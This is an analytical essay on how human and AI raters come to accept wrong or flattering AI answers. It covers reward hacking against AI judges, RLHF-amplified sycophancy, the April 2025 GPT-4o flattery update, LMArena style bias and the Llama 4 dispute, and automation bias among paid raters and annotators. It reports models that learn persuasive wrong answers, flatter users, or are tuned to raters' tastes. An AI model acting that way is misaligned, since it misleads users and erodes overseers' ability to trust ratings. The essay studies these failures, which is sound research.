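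This helps explain why the original reading experiment and its repaired version had such different results. With most of the story missing, the model had little chance of being right, so training could raise the reward mainly by improving the model's arguments. With the full story, training could also raise the reward by making the model right more often. Shortened stories are an artificial handicap, but questions that are too hard for a model would leave it in a similar position. Persuasive wrong answers are therefore most likely when the model is near the limit of its ability and the rater can't tell that the answer is wrong.

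However, a small gap shouldn't be too reassuring. In the version with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, although there were fewer wrong answers.

The effect also doesn't appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval became inflated in three of five runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. A few runs without reward hacking, as in the re-examination, are weak evidence that a setup is safe.

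Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain still left its false positive rate at 72%. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two reduced the rate to 1%, even though it could still see the answer under review. This only works if the judge can solve the problem, and the readers who had three minutes and a long passage mostly could not.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the pattern without handicapping the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could see each problem and the whole visible solution. Accuracy rose from below 67% to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the solutions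 were correct. When the researchers also trained the same model to criticise its solutions, and showed the judge those criticisms, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

In the re-examination, the repaired reading setup might have deteriorated if training had continued, because a run that stops early could record only the initial improvement. Kenton and colleagues could see the decline because they had the correct answers, but a developer who relies on ratings because no answer key exists would see only the rising reward.

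These results make the claim about training more plausible than the original reading experiment did alone. But a frozen AI judge may have blind spots that a varied group of people doesn't share, and developers can collect new ratings as a model changes. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to train a model on human ratings with all the evidence available to it, then give people its wrong answers from before and after training.

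## Chatbots tuned and ranked on user approval

Companies train and rank chatbots using user approval, but people may approve of an answer because they believe it or because they like it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to "your business plan is brilliant" may believe the plan is good, or may just enjoy the praise. If the plan is bad, only the user who believed the answer has accepted an error, but the thumbs-up looks the same in both cases.

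### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much attention to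 short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease and released the new version.

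The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

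The episode shows that users can like a model that its developer considers worse. OpenAI published no figures on how often people approved false statements or believed the flattery, so the episode doesn't show that users accepted errors. The company also published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the flattery.

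### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, explains the scoring. The formula is the one that developers use for reward models, except that each chatbot gets a single score for all its answers. A computer finds the scores that best fit the votes. To estimate how much style contributes, LMSYS added a term for it:

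P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + g × d))

Here s is a chatbot's score, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, d is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore give a ratio of 0.33 when the other answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when it has 500. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

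Length mattered most, with a g of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If LMSYS scaled the differences by their standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time.

The adjustment left the top two models in place but moved several others a long way:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
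|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

LMSYS points out that longer answers may be better, for instance because they show their reasoning, in which case the adjustment takes away credit that a model deserved. The calculation also doesn't measure correctness, so these shifts are evidence that users prefer long, formatted answers, not that they accept errors.

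Arena later extended the method to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

### The Llama 4 dispute

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, people who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena later ranked the public version below older models such as GPT-4o.

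LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder reports that the model's answers in them were consistently longer and more formatted. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the model people could download.

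The experimental version dropped in rank when Arena adjusted for formatting, emoji and tone, so style probably explains part of its success. The dispute was about whether the ranking applied to the right product, and nobody established that voters had mistaken the model's wrong answers for correct ones.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that gives Arena early access to a model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Companies may test several unreleased variants privately, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests. So a company can still tune a model to voters' tastes, as long as it releases that model.

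### Whether votes reward accuracy

In July 2026, Arena began to check facts. It extracted 1.3 million checkable claims from about 130,000 text contests and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. About 87% were true. At an average of five claims per answer, that means roughly two false claims for every three answers.

The chatbots that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than the rest. This comes closer to evidence of over-acceptance, since voters who reliably caught false claims would probably have favored the more factual chatbots more strongly. But the comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show how often people voted for the less accurate of two answers. Voters may also knowingly prefer a useful answer with one wrong date to a refusal with no errors. And checking ten claims by hand takes a long time, so it isn't clear that unpaid voters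 should do it.

Arena now offers a ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%, though visitors have to switch it on. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* says that this option and the style adjustment both address the worry that people will choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) gives some grounds for that worry. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately, including accuracy, brought no significant improvement among crowdworkers. It should have helped if they had noticed the errors but minded them less than bad grammar. This suggests that they often missed the errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiments with assertive answers.

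### Agreeable wrong answers in preference data

Researchers had connected sycophancy to human ratings well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that all five tended to give in to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

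To find out whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

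Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring acceptance of errors. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers agreeing with them. Crowdworkers chose between such an answer and one that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

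The crowdworkers were not the users whose beliefs the answers endorsed, so flattery can't easily explain their wrong choices. More likely, they found the false argument convincing or already shared the misconception. But they reported which answer they preferred, not which one they believed. They also had no internet access, so some of their mistakes may have been reasonable given what they could check.

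The reward model behind Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored the agreeable wrong answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because a bare correction is unhelpful. When the correction included an explanation, it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by generating 4,096 agreeable answers to each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

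### When training amplifies agreement

Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but others decreased when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation. In their idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. For a prompt that contains a false belief, it follows that:

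odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If training gives agreeing answers twice the average weight of correcting ones, the odds become 2 to 4 and the model agrees 33% of the time. If correcting answers get twice the weight instead, it agrees 11% of the time. If the model never agreed before training, neither weighting would make it start.

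The researchers then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which could explain the mixed results from 2023.

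These scores don't show where the preference for agreement came from, because the researchers collected no new human ratings. A small bias in the ratings might be enough to produce it. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting, found that biasing less than 1% of the training data could produce a significant bias.

### Why users' votes differ from paid ratings

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. For HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues analysed, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. For Chatbot Arena, people using the site voted on answers. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared answers in a project about differences in values.

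An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
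| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. The exception was Arena voters' strong preference for answers endorsing invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which the other two groups shared barely or not at all. This looks more like a taste for validation than a failure to spot factual errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but a weak average preference could still do harm if training amplifies it on the prompts where it is strong.

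The difference may arise partly because Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes ratings favor sycophantic answers more, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. A separate rater may not hold that belief. The table is consistent with the conjecture but can't confirm it, since the three datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions.

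Arena voters also have no financial reason to be careful, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their raters more for correct verdicts. Arena can only look for suspicious voting patterns, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began removing votes from people who seemed to be choosing arbitrarily. In 2026, when it turned ordinary chats into contests between two answers, it also had to correct for voters favouring the one on the left.

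Unlike paid raters, users can find out whether the recipe worked or the advice was good, but they often press the thumbs-up button before they know. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop suggests that waiting for the outcome before collecting feedback can help.

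## Effort, pay and the checking of AI-extracted figures

Paid raters often have to choose between checking an answer and moving on to the next one. If a check takes several minutes and nobody is likely to notice a missed error, a rater may earn more by approving whatever looks plausible. This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough judgment instead of working to find the best one. Better incentives or easier checks should make raters who satisfice more careful, but more pay will do little for raters who accept wrong answers because they can't recognise the errors.

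### When checking pays

Suppose a company pays raters per item and audits some of their work. Checking takes longer than approving after a quick read, so a rater who checks completes fewer items, but is less likely to approve an error that an auditor then finds. A rater who cares only about money should check when:

q × e × d × F > (r / a) × (c − a)

The left side is the expected penalty checking avoids, where q is the chance of an audit, e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d is the chance that a check finds an error, and F is the penalty for an error found in an audit. The right side is the pay the rater gives up by checking. The rater earns r per item and needs a seconds to accept an answer or c seconds to check it.

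In an invented example, a rater earns $0.20 per item and takes 30 seconds to accept an answer or 180 seconds to check one. The rater could approve five more answers in the extra 150 seconds, so each check costs $1.00 in lost earnings. If the company audits 5% of items, the model is wrong 10% of the time and a check finds 70% of errors, checking avoids a penalty on 0.35% of items. The rater therefore loses money by checking unless the penalty exceeds $1.00 / 0.0035, or about $286, which is the pay for more than 1,400 items.

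| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $286 |
| The company audits 20% of items instead of 5% | $71 |
| A check takes 60 seconds instead of 180 | $57 |
| The model is wrong 1% of the time instead of 10% | $2,857 |
| A check finds 10% of errors instead of 70% | $2,000 |

For the developer, checking 100 answers costs $100 in raters' time and finds 7 errors, or about $14 per error. A developer who loses more than that from each approved error would want raters to check. But checking is worthwhile for the rater only if the penalty for a caught error is 20 times as high, because the company audits only one item in 20.

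A company couldn't solve this with fines alone. Even a careful rater would miss 30 errors in 1,000 items, and auditors would find one or two of them. At $286 each, the fines would average about $430, more than twice the $200 the rater earned. The company could instead pay for the time that checking takes, or secretly add answers it knows are wrong. If these made up 5% of a rater's items, a penalty of about $29 would be enough.

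Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar result for people who either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when:

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

Here λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is 6 cents, there is no penalty and the effort costs the equivalent of 1 cent. Someone who would be right 80% of the time by making the effort should instead accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time. This holds even if the person knows exactly how often the AI errs, so over-reliance doesn't require misplaced trust.

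### Pay and time limits in commercial rating

Many commercial raters earn an hourly wage, but time limits can put them under similar pressure. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of those workers felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker had five minutes for each fact-check. Another said that if a five-minute task took ten minutes, they were paid for only five.

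The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. But ten current and former raters of Google's AI products gave similar accounts to Varsha Bansal for a Guardian investigation, which Antonio Casilli (2025) reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. These raters worked for the contractor GlobalLogic, where pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. A supervisor told another rater to "just get the numbers done". Google said that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models.

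In the union survey, 31% of respondents said an employer had suspended them at some point, usually without pay. At the median wage and hours, a week's suspension would cost a rater $435, more than the $286 in the invented example. A rater who expected a suspension for one missed error might find checking worthwhile. But only 14% of respondents thought their employer's performance measures were completely clear. A timer also records every slow task, while an audit catches only some missed errors, so slow work is in that respect riskier than careless work.

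Specialists can earn much more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. The median rate on AITraining.jobs' job board, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, was $50 an hour in December 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, listed rates for work in law, medicine and finance that ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying. Raters may earn less than these advertised rates if they spend unpaid hours waiting for tasks.

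If a company doubles the rate per item, raters lose twice as much in potential earnings for each second they spend checking, so higher pay doesn't necessarily make checking worthwhile. It could still help by making the job worth keeping or by attracting people who know the subject.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work

None of these reports measured how many wrong answers raters approved. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of extra effort directly. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each claim correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers emissions along a company's value chain, apart from its direct emissions and those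 from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the suggestions, copying the kinds of errors language models had made in an earlier project. Unlike many labelling tasks, this one had objective answers, which experts had established.

Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so in signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have shifted their criterion towards accepting.

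Survey researchers have often observed that some respondents learn to answer "no" to a question when "yes" leads to several follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues based their hypotheses on research into a related procedure, dependent verification, in which someone checks a code that another person has already assigned to a survey answer. Checkers may accept the existing code to save mental effort, because they like its source, or because they assume there is some logic behind it.

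The typing requirement's effect on overall accuracy is less clear. The paper reports significantly higher accuracy with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%), but the change was not significant in its regression. The percentages are raw averages, whereas the regression adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. The researchers assigned the requirement at random, so adjusting for personal characteristics should matter little, although a two-point difference can easily lose statistical significance.

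Adjusting for time is more questionable because it could have hidden part of the requirement's effect. The requirement may have made people spend longer on the task, and in the regression, people who spent longer were more accurate.

Accuracy can rise even when people miss more errors. Beck and colleagues calculated it from the last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones:

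accuracy = (4 × share of wrong figures rejected + 3 × share of correct figures accepted) / 7

For example, if people rejected 2 percentage points fewer of the wrong figures but accepted about 7 points more of the correct ones, accuracy would rise by 2 points. One correct figure, from a BlackBerry report, looked wrong to most participants, and only 21% judged it correctly. On a table like that, people who are reluctant to reject anything will score higher without checking more carefully. The raw average could therefore be higher even if people were saving effort.

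Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that rejecting a figure takes no more work than accepting it.

### Paying for accuracy

Beck and colleagues tested whether a bonus for accuracy would improve performance, as it should if raters skip checks to save effort. They offered half of their participants £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no clear effect on any measure of performance.

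The researchers think that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. With an average chance of winning, a participant could expect only 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. Extra care would earn the bonus only if it put the person in the top 10%. Such a weak incentive should have little effect even on people who respond to money, so this result is poor evidence against the effort explanation.

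Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used a stronger incentive. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. In one experiment, 114 people earned $0.01 for each correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. The same people worked at both rates, so a difference in ability can't explain the result. At the lower rate, they evidently accepted some wrong answers they could have caught.

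In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake overrode AI advice more often and were more accurate, but they were still less willing to say they didn't know than people who got no advice.

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for working independently. They gave 180 participants five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared.

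| Pay per image | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p if correct | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p if correct, plus 3p for solving it independently | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p if correct, plus 6p for solving it independently when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers but barely changed overall accuracy. The accuracy differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance with 60 people per group, although the paper reports them as highly significant. The larger gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but it was only a quarter of a standard deviation.

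Some participants chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The rate was 45% in the group that could always earn a bonus and 17% in the group that never could. These figures overstate the gaming because they include people who honestly reached the same answer, but several participants described doing it for the money. A company that paid raters for each check might have the same problem, because a rater can click "checked" without checking.

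### Making answers easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to check the AI. Sometimes the AI only named an exit, and sometimes it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a person could find the error by following the route instead of solving the whole maze.

In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route. Seeing the route made no clear difference in 10 by 10 mazes, as the researchers expected, because those mazes were easy to solve without help. The researchers had expected the route to help in 25 by 25 mazes but found no clear benefit.

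People also accepted more wrong answers when the AI gave its route as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", than when it showed the highlighted line. The written list was no better than no explanation. Both formats described the same route, which suggests that the line helped because it was easier to check.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer when they can easily see it is wrong. But real systems rarely mark their own errors so reliably, and if one did, its developer could use those marks to correct the answers.

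Another experiment found that people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. It offered 76 people a choice between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to estimate how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in the medium mazes than in the small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

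One of the maze results could also be due to an inability to check the answers correctly. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Larger mazes take longer to check, but they are also easier to get wrong. The researchers kept only small mazes that every pilot participant solved and larger mazes that at least one did not.

### What raters expect from the AI

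Under the cost-benefit model, people should check more when they expect the AI to make more errors, because checking is then more worthwhile. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven suggestions. They may not have noticed the early errors, or may not have thought three suggestions were enough to judge the system. Students in Manzey and colleagues' study did become more careful after seeing an aid fail, but their task was longer.

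Attitudes to AI were more clearly related to performance. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall, and regressions gave similar results. Sceptics may have checked more because they expected more errors. But the study did not assign attitudes at random, so another trait, such as careful reading, could explain both the scepticism and the accuracy.

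### Errors that raters don't recognise

Participants in the emissions task caught 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required a conceptual understanding of the reporting rules, compared with the 50% they would have caught by answering at random.

Participants caught most of the typing errors, so they must usually have compared the suggested figure with the table rather than approving every suggestion to save time. That comparison won't reveal a conceptual error if the number appears in the table but doesn't meet the definition. But each type of error appeared in only a few tables, so some of the difference between error types may come from the particular tables.

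Inability isn't the only reason for this, because the tutorial and the bottom of each screen explained the rules. Some participants might have caught more conceptual errors by studying those rules for longer. But the timing data give little sign of haste. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on both the tables they judged correctly and those they misjudged. In the regression, people who spent more time on the whole task missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

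Saved effort is also an unlikely explanation for the mistakes of Wen and colleagues' readers, who used all of their time.

In the cost-benefit model, a rater who struggles to recognise errors has a low d, the chance that a check finds an error. If d were 31% in the invented example, the penalty would have to exceed $645 to make checking worthwhile. If the rater can't recognise an error, d is zero and no penalty would make checking worthwhile. A developer would need to find a rater who knows the subject, or give the rater reliable evidence to check against.

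Google has sometimes made checking harder. Bansal reports that in December 2024 Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater later had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either. Higher hourly pay or more time per answer would help that rater only if he could learn enough to recognise the mistakes.

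## Annotators shown an AI-suggested label

The emissions figures that Beck and colleagues asked people to check were either right or wrong. Annotators also label things that are open to interpretation, such as whether a comment is hateful or why someone chose to get vaccinated. On these tasks, AI suggestions can change the labels without anyone making an obvious mistake. A model can then look more accurate because people have copied its answers.

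### Labelling conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions affect this kind of labelling. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 350 crowdworkers, who made 7,000 annotations.

Most of the annotators read excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels, such as "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism", and annotators ticked any that applied. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. There were four conditions:

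- Annotators saw no suggestions.
- They saw a list of "Suggested tags" from GPT-4 below the excerpt.
- They saw the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- They saw GPT-4's suggested labels already highlighted among the options.

Annotators took longer when shown suggestions, although the researchers had expected suggestions to save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 with a list. They may have spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were.

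Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, with small to medium effects. But they did no better on test questions, where about 12% of answers were wrong across all conditions. Nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on the labels for these questions, so the questions could detect inattention but not a poor grasp of the harder cases.

The suggestions had a much larger effect on the labels themselves. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

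| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting can exaggerate how much suggestions changed individual annotators' choices. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, a majority will choose it 41% of the time. If suggestions raise each person's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. A 25-point change in individual choices becomes a 43-point change in the final labels. Real labels vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration.

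The changes could affect a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, annotators found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data. With a list of suggestions, they found 19, which made this motive as common as wanting to get back to normal.

### How a model benefits from its own suggestions

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's. This becomes circular if the people saw the model's labels first:

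1. The model suggests labels, some of which people wouldn't have chosen.
2. People review the suggestions and accept many of them.
3. The developer treats the reviewed labels as gold labels.
4. The developer scores the model against them, so it gets credit for each mistake that people accepted.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a common score that runs from 0 to 1. For a single label:

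F1 = 2 × excerpts labelled by both / (excerpts labelled by the model + excerpts labelled by people)

For the label about basing decisions on data, GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.36 against annotators who had seen no suggestions, and the same labels scored 0.81 against annotators who had seen them. These scores are consistent with GPT-4 having suggested the label for 18 excerpts. (An appendix lists 12, which is too few to produce a score of 0.81.) The unaided annotators chose 4 excerpts, all among the 18, so F1 was 2 × 4 / (18 + 4) = 0.36. The aided annotators chose 19, including 15 of the 18, so F1 was 2 × 15 / (18 + 19) = 0.81.

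Across all 20 labels, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions, and Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they saw Llama 3.1's suggestions.

Circular scoring can also make a worse model look better than its rival. Suppose model A labels 50 of 100 items correctly and model B labels 60 correctly. People review A's labels, leave the correct ones alone, fix 40% of the wrong ones and accept the other 60%. The developer then scores both models against the reviewed labels:

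| Items | Number | A matches the reviewed label | B matches the reviewed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Only A right | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Only B right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong in different ways | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 51 |

B is the better model, but A appears to be far ahead. B is marked wrong on 15 correct answers because people accepted A's wrong ones, and it is marked right on 6 mistakes that it shares with A.

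Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found both effects in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Trained students corrected how two parsers, Turbo and RBG, had analysed 360 sentences. A parser is a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. For comparison, other students analysed the same sentences from scratch and a second student corrected their work. The students making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced each analysis.

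| Source of the gold labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people had made from scratch, but each scored higher than the other when people had started from its output. Each also scored somewhat higher against labels based on the other parser's output than against labels made from scratch, because the two parsers produced some of the same labels. Language models may also have tendencies in common. In the vaccine study, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than they matched those of unaided people (0.44).

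Annotators may agree because they all saw the same suggested label, so high agreement, which researchers usually take as a sign of good labels, can't reveal automation bias. Beck and colleagues make this point about pre-annotation in general, and cite earlier work in which pre-annotation produced more systematic errors than labelling by hand. Adding more annotators doesn't average out these errors.

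### When adopting a suggestion is an error

The vaccine study doesn't show that the aided labels were worse. An annotator choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may serve as a reminder. The unaided annotators often disagreed, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard. Someone would have had to compare the two sets of labels blind to find out which was better.

Berzak and colleagues had judges compare the corrected parser output with the corrected human analysis. Where the two differed, judges preferred the human version 57% to 64% of the time. This rose to between 74% and 85% where a student had approved a choice that only one parser had made, and fell to between 52% and 58% where both parsers had made the same choice. So the students had accepted some mistakes, but many of the suggestions they accepted were about as good as what a person would have written.

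Suggestions can also save experts time. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with trained annotators at the Global Terrorism Database, who read news reports and record details such as an attack's location, target and number of deaths. Suggestions from GPT-4o mini cut the time this took by 25%. The annotators used about 60% of the suggestions, from 40% of those for location to 92% of those for country.

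Annotators who hadn't seen the suggestions still gave the model's answer about 55% of the time, close to how often they agreed with each other. The 60% and 55% figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the model mostly saved annotators from typing what they would have written anyway. In the vaccine study, by contrast, overlap with the model doubled.

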